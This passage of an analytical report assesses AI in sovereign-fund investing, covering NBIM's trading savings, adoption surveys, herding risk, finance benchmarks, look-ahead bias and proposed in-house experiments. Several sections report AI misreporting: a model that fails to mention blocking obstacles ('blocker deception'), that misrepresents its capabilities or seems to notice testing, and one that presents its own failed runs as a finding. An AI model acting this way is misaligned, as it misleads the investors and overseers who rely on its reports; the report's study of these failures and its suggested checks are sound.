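NBIM's best figure also comes from trading. A fund that buys a million shares tends to push up the price as it buys, so it can save money by trading less or timing its trades better. Tangen told parliament that NBIM had cut trading costs by 30 per cent between 2023 and 2025, or 4.8 billion kroner, and that AI was a significant part of the reason. In its own report on the same three years, NBIM also gives a cut of about 30 per cent, but estimates the saving at 5.8 billion kroner. It attributes the saving to AI, reorganised trading teams, closer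 relationships with brokers and better market conditions, and doesn't say how much each contributed.

This success would be hard to repeat at Mubadala, which makes only about 40 deals a year. NBIM settled about 1.4 million trades in those three years, roughly 470,000 a year, and staff could compare the price of each one with the market.

NBIM's productivity figure is much weaker evidence. Tangen said that staff had reached the target of a gain of over 20 per cent, based on an internal survey in which they reported on their own use of AI. *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) reports that he had set that goal about three years earlier. *Norway's sovereign wealth fund turns to AI* (Semafor, 2025) reports that by May 2025 he had cited internal polls showing a 15 per cent gain. He also once told employees to "get on board or find a new place to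 work", according to *Inside NBIM's AI playbook to hone investment edge*. Staff who know his target and his opinion of doubters have an obvious reason to report a high number.

The Profit Elevator's newsletter *Securing the Future* reported that NBIM had saved 213,000 hours, a figure it took from Anthropic, which sells Claude to NBIM. That is about 313 hours per employee. If the figure covers one year of 1,700 working hours, the saving is 18 per cent, so it may well be the survey result expressed in hours.

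NBIM's staffing and costs provide a rough check on whether its staff saved a fifth of their time. It grew from 572 employees in 2022 to 678 in 2025, mainly in operations, IT security and risk management. Its internal management costs fell from 0.030 to 0.023 per cent of the fund, but the fund grew by about 70 per cent, so the amount spent rose from about 3.7 billion kroner to 4.9 billion, based on year-end values. The wage bill shows no saving so far, but staff may still have saved the time and used it for more or better work. If so, the quality of that work should eventually improve.

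It hasn't appeared clearly in returns either. In 2023–25 the fund trailed its benchmark, the index against which Norway judges it, by 0.31 percentage points a year. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strong return on the fund's investments* puts the shortfall in 2025 alone at 50 billion kroner, more than eight times the larger estimate of the three-year trading saving. Property caused most of the shortfall, so blaming AI would be unfair. The results of NBIM's in-house stock pickers are more relevant to Mubadala. They study individual companies and use AI to test the case for buying them, and they reduced the fund's return by 0.02 percentage points a year. They might have done worse without AI, but NBIM has no similar group working without it to compare them with.

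NBIM has one system that could help answer the question, its Investment Simulator, which gives portfolio managers feedback on their decisions and helps them learn from mistakes. By the end of 2025 it supported 159 share portfolios. NBIM could use the simulator's records to compare decisions made with and without a particular AI tool. NBIM's 2026–28 strategy sets another efficiency target, to cut manual processes in half, according to European Pensions' *NBIM ‘all-in on AI’ as it publishes updated strategy*.

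### Surveys: research is common, choosing investments is rare

The best recent survey of state investors is by Invesco (2026), an asset manager that sells products to them. The research firm NMG interviewed 90 sovereign funds and 54 central banks for the survey. For investors more generally, InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reported on a survey by the consultancy Mercer. KPMG (2026) asked senior people at large American firms about AI agents.

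| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invesco | 118 sovereign funds and central banks, January–March 2026 | Do you use AI in your investment process? | 6% extensively, 63% in limited ways |
| Invesco | 112 from the same survey | Can AI raise returns above the market's? | 47% see moderate potential |
| Mercer, in InvestmentNews | 131 asset managers, February–March 2026 | Is AI part of your investment process? | 55% in at least one strategy, 27% in trials, 18% no |
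| Mercer, in InvestmentNews | The same managers | What measurable gains has AI brought? | 69% efficiency, 8% better returns |
| KPMG | 100 leaders in US asset management and private equity, May–June 2026 | Have you deployed AI agents? | 19% yes |

Grace-Curran (2026) reported in *Sovereign funds tiptoe the AI tightrope* that the share of state investors using AI in their investment process rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 69 per cent in 2026. Invesco's breakdown shows that all of the growth came from limited use. Extensive users made up 6 per cent in both years, or about seven institutions in 2026.

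Most investors that use AI use it to find and summarise information. Invesco reports that 72 per cent of sovereign funds and 83 per cent of central banks use it for research. These are probably percentages of AI users only, because just 69 per cent of all the institutions interviewed use AI in their investment process. In that case, about half of all the institutions use AI for research. Far fewer use it to build portfolios, make forecasts or carry out trades.

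Mercer found a similar gap among asset managers. Sixty-eight per cent used AI for insight and analysis, but only 5 per cent let it make investment recommendations or trades with some autonomy. By these standards, Mubadala is an early adopter because it has brought AI into the committee's discussions, but it is not among the few investors that give AI this autonomy.

The 8 per cent who reported better returns amount to about ten managers. This low figure is more credible than most survey results on AI, because asset managers compete for clients and would gain from claiming that AI improved their returns. AI may still have helped the rest, many of whom may have started using it too recently to know.

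Invesco's respondents see more promise for AI in the kind of investing Mubadala does. They expect it to help most with private equity due diligence, credit analysis and research on emerging markets, where a buyer can gain by reading many documents faster than its competitors. In listed shares, more of them expect AI to reduce the gains available, since everyone will have the same tools. These are still expectations, and one European fund told Invesco it would need another four to five years to recover its spending on at least one AI tool.

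### Why saved hours are a poor guide to returns

The hours an AI tool saves are easy to count but worth little compared with the sums invested. Suppose a tool saves a team 2,000 hours on a $600 million purchase. At $150 an hour, that is worth $300,000. If it also makes the team miss a problem and pay 1 per cent too much, the mistake costs $6 million, 20 times the saving. A tool that saved no time could still be well worth buying if it occasionally caught such a problem.

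Investors learn about these larger effects slowly. GIC judges itself mainly by its 20-year return after inflation, which was 3.4 per cent a year to March 2026, according to GIC (2026). If AI added half a percentage point to its annual return from now on, the 20-year figure would be only about an eighth of a percentage point higher after five years.

Investors can test forecasts long before they sell a company. A proposal for a school company predicts enrolment, fees and costs for each year, and staff can check the first year's predictions against that year's accounts. An investor could compare the errors in forecasts that staff made with AI and without it. None of the funds described here has published such a comparison, although each has the records to attempt one.

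The known cases also probably make AI in investing look more successful than it is, because investors have reason to show a working tool at a conference and little reason to announce that they dropped one. This makes the less flattering details especially useful. NBIM admits that its tools still make errors. Advent built its own language model, Advent GPT, and later moved to a system that combines several outside models.

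### Whether investors will make the same mistakes

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would make a market shock worse. In Mercer's survey, 24 per cent of managers named risks to the whole system, such as herding, among the most significant gaps in existing rules.

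Suppose ten investors each have a 10 per cent chance of overlooking a certain risk. On average one of them will overlook it, whether or not they use the same model. But the chance that all ten overlook it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, and one in ten if they all rely on one model and accept its answer. In a share market, all ten would then try to sell when the risk became obvious, and the price would fall much further than if only one had sold.

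In private deals the damage would come mainly through auctions. A buyer would value the school company from earlier at about $970 million if it noticed the rising rent and $1.11 billion if it didn't. If one bidder offered $1.11 billion and later learned that everyone else had offered around $970 million, it would have a strong hint that it had missed something. But if all the bidders used a model that misread the leases, they would all offer around $1.11 billion, and the winner would feel reassured. The mistake might go unnoticed until the rent rose or the next buyer read the leases more carefully.

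The usual reply is that investors have different data and different aims. Advent's IC Robot draws on Advent's own papers, which no competitor has. NBIM must stay close to an index of thousands of shares and bonds, while Mubadala buys large stakes in private companies and also has to support the UAE's economy. NBIM and Mubadala could therefore get the same report on a factory and still act differently. The three investors also use different AI suppliers, with NBIM using Claude, Advent using several companies' models, and Mubadala using OpenAI's under its new agreement.

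This reply is persuasive for the final choice of what to buy, but less so for the reading that comes before it. In an auction, the seller normally gives every serious bidder the same accounts and contracts, so the bidders' data on that company are not really separate. Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee different errors either. A committee's private records would help only if they contained a similar lease that had caused trouble before.

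Investors copied one another long before AI. They hire the same consultants and attend the same conferences, and NBIM made avoiding "herd mentality" one of its aims for 2023–25. An AI system that reads every page could reduce copying if it gave a small team enough confidence to disagree with the market. Whether AI increases copying depends on how often staff check its answers against the original documents, and none of the surveys measured that.

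Abu Dhabi's government owns several large investors and would bear their losses together, so it has a particular reason to care whether they rely on the same AI models. Mubadala and MGX both use AI to inform their boards and committees, but MGX hasn't disclosed which models Ain uses. If they are the same as Mubadala's, an error that overstated the value of AI companies could affect both investors in the same month, even if their formal mandates are separate.

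## How AI performs in tests of analysis, investment selection and risk assessment

Testing how well AI analyses a company is much easier than testing how well it chooses investments, because investments take years to show results. OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, two weeks after it signed with Mubadala. Some of the best tests therefore have results only for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

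### Reading accounts and building valuations

The most detailed test of analysis is *Finance Agent v2* from Vals AI, a company that compares AI models. The test has 927 questions about listed companies. Vals AI keeps 450 of them secret and bases its published scores on those, so that developers can't train their models on the answers. Each model gets tools to search American company filings and the web, read documents, look up share prices and do calculations, and has two hours per question.

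One question concerns Centene, an American health insurer. US insurers must pay rebates if they spend less than 80 or 85 per cent of their premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. The model had to work out whether Centene was closer to owing a rebate in 2020 or in 2025. It found the medical costs and premiums for both years in the filings, calculated shares of 86.2 per cent for 2020 and 91.9 per cent for 2025, and correctly chose 2020. The main difficulty was finding the right four numbers in hundreds of pages, since the arithmetic is simple.

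Each question has several weighted checks, and an answer that fails a check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero. Suppose a question about a school operator has a dealbreaker on the yearly rent and a check worth 20 per cent on when the leases end. An answer that gets only the date wrong scores 80 per cent, but one that gets the rent wrong scores zero. This is a sensible way to mark investment work because one wrong number can spoil a valuation.

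As of 29 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the 81 models with 65.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra came 34th with 53.5 per cent. OpenAI's best result was 55.0 per cent, from GPT-5.6 Luna, an older model that cost 28 cents a question against $6.82 for GPT-6 Astra. The test has 450 questions, so chance in which ones Vals AI picked could easily move a score by two points, and small gaps mean little. The 12-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and the leader is too large to be explained this way. GPT-6.2 Astra has no score because Vals AI has replaced this version of the test and no longer runs it on new models.

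The best score on each kind of question varies enormously:

| Kind of question | Example | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| General qualitative | Compare how three retailers divide their spending | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Compare how quickly two retailers sell their stock | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Measure how a share reacted to an announced sale | 79.7% |
| Comparables | Rank large banks by their spare capital | 52.0% |
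| Precedents | Work out the price multiples buyers paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Build a valuation from forecast cash flows | 34.5% |

The last three rows matter most to an investor like Mubadala because they correspond to the three valuation methods in the "football field" chart that its AI committee member checks. Models are good at collecting facts for an investment memo and much worse at the valuations that the committee votes on.

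Strict marking lowers the scores further. When Vals AI gave credit only to answers that passed every check, the best model scored about half. The company reports 50.9 per cent in one place and 55.8 per cent in another, probably because it updated only one figure when a new model took the lead.

Private deals differ from this test in ways that could make the agent's work easier or harder. A seller usually puts its documents in one place, so the agent has less searching to do. But the files may include scanned leases and spreadsheets with unexplained labels, while American listed companies file in fairly standard formats. Vals AI also uses three language models to mark the answers, and it chose only questions with a single correct answer. That leaves out questions nobody can answer in advance, such as whether parents will accept higher school fees.

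### Broader tests of professional work

OpenAI's GDPval test covers tasks from 44 occupations, including financial and investment analysts. Human judges compare a model's work with a professional's. GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71 per cent of the comparisons in December 2025, according to DevContentOps' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.2* (2025). dig.watch's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work* reports that the model worked more than eleven times as fast as the professionals.

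This result is a year old and averages in jobs such as nursing, so it doesn't measure performance in finance alone. It also counts how often the model's work was worse than a professional's, but not how much worse. If 29 memos out of 100 are worse, it matters greatly whether they are a little less clear or contain a wrong price.

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched on 1 November 2026, is far harder. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with 19.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4 per cent. Safety filters held both models back in fields unrelated to Mubadala's work, such as biology. Finance and law, however, were among the hardest fields, and by default a finance answer either passes or fails. The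 designers left out property, which Mubadala also buys.

In October, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff marked the output by the standards they apply to colleagues. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, with an average of 65 per cent.

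According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the 65 per cent score is the share of the marking criteria that the models' work met, not the share of tasks they completed. Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. The unmet criteria can also be the important ones. In a trial experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models. An analyst making an equivalent mistake might omit half of a company's branches from a spreadsheet and then report that its sales had collapsed.

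Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre, the task closest to an infrastructure investor's work.

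Some of the weaknesses Hong describes would be awkward at Mubadala. Models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings, which is the main purpose of an investment memo. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If Mubadala used one model to both draft and judge memos, the model might favour its own.

OpenAI's models do better on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, against 55.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than its predecessor at less than a third of the cost. But Keverenge (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that early users complained of unproductive loops, confusing answers and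 tasks that the models marked as finished too soon. OpenAI thinks some of these testers missed its last-minute improvements.

Tests like these probably overstate AI's ability in one respect. Epoch researchers concluded in February that tests of "economic value" use tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. In a test, someone has already chosen the question and gathered most of the material. An analyst at Mubadala may spend a week finding out that the main issue is a school's licence and then persuading the seller to hand over the file.

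### Look-ahead bias

To test whether AI can find good investments, researchers often use history. They give a model the information available on some past date, ask what it would buy, and calculate what the purchase would have earned. The danger is look-ahead bias, the error of testing a forecaster on events whose outcome it has already seen. It arises like this:

1. A developer trains a model on text up to the end of 2025. The text includes articles from 2024 about a school company whose shares doubled.
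2. A researcher gives the model the company's accounts for 2022, tells it that today is 1 January 2023, and asks whether to buy.
3. The model recommends buying, partly because it has learned from the later articles that the company did well.
4. The researcher counts this as a successful forecast.
5. An investor uses the model in 2026 on a company whose future nobody has written about yet, and the apparent skill is gone.

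The effect can be large even if the model has memorised only some of the outcomes. Suppose it has memorised 40 per cent of the outcomes in a test and forecasts the rest with 52 per cent accuracy. It will score about 71 per cent on the test (40 per cent from memory plus 52 per cent of the other 60 per cent), but only 52 per cent on new cases.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could recall exact past values of economic figures and still used this knowledge when told to ignore anything after a given historical date. Hiding company names helped little, because the models could often work out the company and the date from small clues.

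The cleaner method is to test the model on events after its training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. The researcher records the model's choices and later compares them with what happened. The training data can't include articles about the outcome, because none had been written yet. The researcher must also control the model's tools, since a model with a 2025 cutoff can still find the answer if it searches the web in 2026. Every new version of the model has a later cutoff and needs a new test period.

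### Investing tests on listed shares

In *Profit Mirage* (2025), Li, Zeng and colleagues found that trading agents with impressive historical returns lost their advantage when tested on data from after the models' knowledge cutoff.

Another weakness of historical tests is that they often cover only a few famous shares over a few months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a testing system, FINSABER, and used it to retest AI investing strategies on more than 100 shares over two decades. Most of the advantage that earlier studies had reported disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too bold when they fell. The longer, broader test is much more convincing, because someone who wants to show that a method works can usually find a few shares and a period for which it did.

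Two other tests used recent or live markets. In StockBench, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) had models trade 20 large American shares from March to June 2025, using daily prices, company data and news. Most struggled to beat an investor who bought and held the shares, though several did better. In LiveTradeBench, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models trade for 50 days in American shares and in markets where people bet on events. A model's rank in a popular test of general ability poorly predicted its trading results.

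Live tests avoid look-ahead bias but are usually too short to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a portfolio's daily return typically differs from the market's by one percentage point. Over 50 days, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about seven points, because random gaps grow with the square root of the number of days. An advantage of 5 per cent a year would add only about one point in that time. If 21 models had no skill and their luck was independent, the luckiest would finish about 13 points ahead of the market on average. Winning such a contest is therefore weak evidence of skill.

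All four studies date from 2025 and tested models that are now more than a year old. There is little newer evidence about OpenAI's models. An executive at the trading firm Jane Street described GPT-6 Astra as "a clear step forward in trading intuition evaluations" over GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI, which published the remark, gave no scores. Jane Street's expertise in trading gives its opinion some weight, but the new model could be better than the old one and still do worse than the market.

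### From listed shares to private companies

Bargains are harder to find among listed shares than among private companies. Thousands of people read each listed company's accounts, and its share price already reflects most of what they noticed. A private company may have only five serious bidders, each with a few weeks to read its files. A bidder whose AI system reads every lease could find something the other four missed, so a model that fails to beat the share market might still help Mubadala.

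Private deals are also harder in ways that a test of picking shares doesn't measure. Mubadala may have to keep a stake in a school company for years, whereas a fund that regrets buying a listed share can sell it quickly. Mubadala also has to negotiate the price of a private stake, and may then change the company's management. The test results therefore apply best to the fifth of Mubadala's portfolio that is in public markets.

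Mubadala could run its own test on old proposals. It has an advantage over outside researchers because the later accounts of many private companies never appeared online, so a model's training data is less likely to show how the investments turned out. Staff would have to remove monitoring reports and other later papers from the files. Some bias would remain, because the training data would include the pandemic school closures of 2020 even if it contained nothing about a company that Mubadala considered in 2019.

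### What a screen passes and what it misses

Suppose Mubadala receives 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are good, and an AI screen passes 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the rest.

| | Good proposals | Bad proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Rejected | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 proposals on the list, about 30 per cent, are good, because good proposals are rare to begin with, as in the earlier filter example. The screen is still useful, since a proposal on the list is about six times as likely to be good as one picked at random. To make half the list good without losing any more good proposals, Mubadala would have to cut the share of bad proposals that pass from 10 per cent to about 4.

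If a second screen had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first screen's, it would pass 32 of the 40 good proposals and 9 or 10 of the 95 bad ones, so more than three-quarters of the remaining proposals would be good. But a second screen that uses the same model and the same summary may repeat the first one's decisions.

Rereading the rejected proposals would be a slow way to find the ten good ones. If staff reread a random 100 of the 865, they would find one or two of the ten on average, and they would have about a 30% chance of finding none. Both figures assume that staff would recognise a good proposal when they reread it.

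### Forecasting risks

Testers usually judge forecasts of events by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives a 10 per cent chance that a large customer will leave and the customer stays, the score is 0.1², or 0.01. If the customer leaves, it is 0.9², or 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

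ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, prevents look-ahead bias by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for the best human forecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, where lower is better. It expected models to catch up around November 2026 if they kept improving at the same pace, so they may already have done so. This is encouraging for assessing broad risks such as wars, elections and interest rates, but less informative about risks involving a private company's customers, on which there may be no news.

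Testing whether a model can predict if a borrower will repay requires a similar test on loans made after the training cutoff. The bank question in Finance Agent v2 is related but easier, because a model can use banks' filings to rank them by spare capital without predicting which will fail. Spare capital is what a bank holds above the regulatory minimum and can use to absorb losses.

A credit test also needs many loans. If a model correctly gives each of 500 loans a 2 per cent chance of default, about ten will default, though luck will typically move that number by about three. If the true risk is 3 per cent, about 15 will default. The likely numbers of defaults overlap so much that Mubadala may not be able to tell, even from 500 loans, whether its model is understating risk by a third.

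### Finding problems in documents

OpenAI's models have become very good at retrieving a passage from a long text. In one test, the model must return a particular item from among several similar ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent on texts of between about 500,000 and a million tokens, up from 73.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. A token is a piece of a word, and a million tokens fill roughly 1,500 dense pages.

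Due diligence is harder because nobody tells the reader which passage to look for. The best model scored 74.5 per cent on the disclosure questions in Vals AI's test and 60.5 per cent on adjustments to reported figures. If a seller's files contained four serious problems and an AI system had a 75 per cent chance of finding each one independently, it would have about a 32 per cent chance of finding them all.

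Mubadala could afford to have several companies' models read every document on every deal. Rojas gives the price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens. At 500 words a page, 5,000 pages come to about 3.3 million tokens, so reading them once would cost about $27, plus $40 per million output tokens. The staff time needed to check the models' findings would cost far more.

OpenAI reported an error rate of 4.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on its internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrote that the new model was three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities. The two error rates differ by about the same ratio, so the benchmark probably measures false claims about what the model can do. The 4.2 per cent figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how many facts in an investment memo would be wrong.

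### Obstacles that the model doesn't mention

GPT-6.2 Astra has a weakness that matters for due diligence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two of the company's tests, the model failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI calls the problem "blocker deception" and devotes a section to it in the model's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

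Suppose Mubadala asks an agent to check five years of a school company's tax records, and the file for 2023 won't open. A careful analyst would mention the unopened file at the top of the report, because a seller may have a reason for leaving out a bad year. If the agent checks the other four years and reports no problems without mentioning 2023, its report is accurate for those years, but the committee will think it checked all five.

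The success of the Codex instructions shows that a customer can reduce the problem without waiting for a new model. But Mubadala's system may not include those instructions, in which case Inception42 or Mubadala's own staff would have to write similar ones and test them on investment files. A substantial reduction also still leaves some omissions, and OpenAI's tests weren't about due diligence.

Ordinary software offers better protection. A simple program can compare the files the agent should have read with those it opened, and put any gap on the first page of the memo. Mubadala could also occasionally remove a file to see whether the report mentions that it is missing. These trials should look like normal work because, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when someone was testing it.

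### Analysts with and without AI

Mubadala's staff will work with the AI, so the most useful experiment would compare analysts who have it with analysts who don't. Most finance tests compare AI with people instead. In Deep FinResearch Bench, professional analysts scored 2.84 on a four-point scale for complete research reports and AI scored 2.31, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a guide from AllMind, which sells AI research software. The guide dates from August, before GPT-6 Astra.

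In the best-known relevant experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group but not others. On tasks such as inventing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. Consultants had to read interviews and a spreadsheet, then recommend which of its brands a company should invest in. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to give the right answer.

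Current models have replaced GPT-4 and would probably solve that case, but the finding about people may still hold. The consultants had the evidence in front of them, and many still accepted a persuasive wrong answer. Because a better model is wrong less often, people could also check it less.

An analyst who checks the files independently can greatly reduce the share of serious problems missed. If the AI misses 25 per cent and the analyst misses 20 per cent, together they miss about 5 per cent, provided that they don't tend to miss the same ones. If the analyst reads only the AI's report, the two together still miss 25 per cent, more than the analyst would miss by reading the files alone.

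Mubadala has enough work to run this experiment itself. It could plant known problems in old files, then randomly choose which teams may use the AI. If teams find 70 per cent of the problems without the AI and 80 per cent with it, the study would need about 290 problems in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. Preparing the files would be a lot of work, but the experiment would take far less time than comparing investment returns.

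### Where the tests agree and where they clash

The most consistent result across the tests is that AI does better on tasks with a definite answer. Models find figures in filings more reliably than they build valuations, and Epoch's staff likewise found them better at data analysis than at open-ended research. This favours Mubadala using the AI first to collect facts and check documents for contradictions, with a person responsible for the forecast.

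GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19 per cent on GDPx, while GPT-5.2, a much older model, scored 71 per cent on GDPval. Much of the difference is probably due to GDPx's harder tasks and stricter marking. If a memo has to pass ten checks and a model passes each one 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the model's average score is 90 per cent but only 35 per cent of its memos pass all ten. An investor that reviews every memo can use the average score, but the share of memos that pass every check matters more to an investor that sends them straight to its committee.

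The rankings conflict, and differences in marking can't fully explain why. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx but was far behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Google's models led Finance Agent v2, but Kan and colleagues found them well behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's in nearly all the fields in GDPx. One reason may be that GDPx covers work as different as chip design and law, while Finance Agent v2 covers only company filings. On the published evidence, OpenAI is a reasonable choice of supplier for Mubadala, but not clearly the best for financial analysis. Mubadala would learn more from testing three suppliers' models on a few dozen of its own past deals than from any of these rankings.
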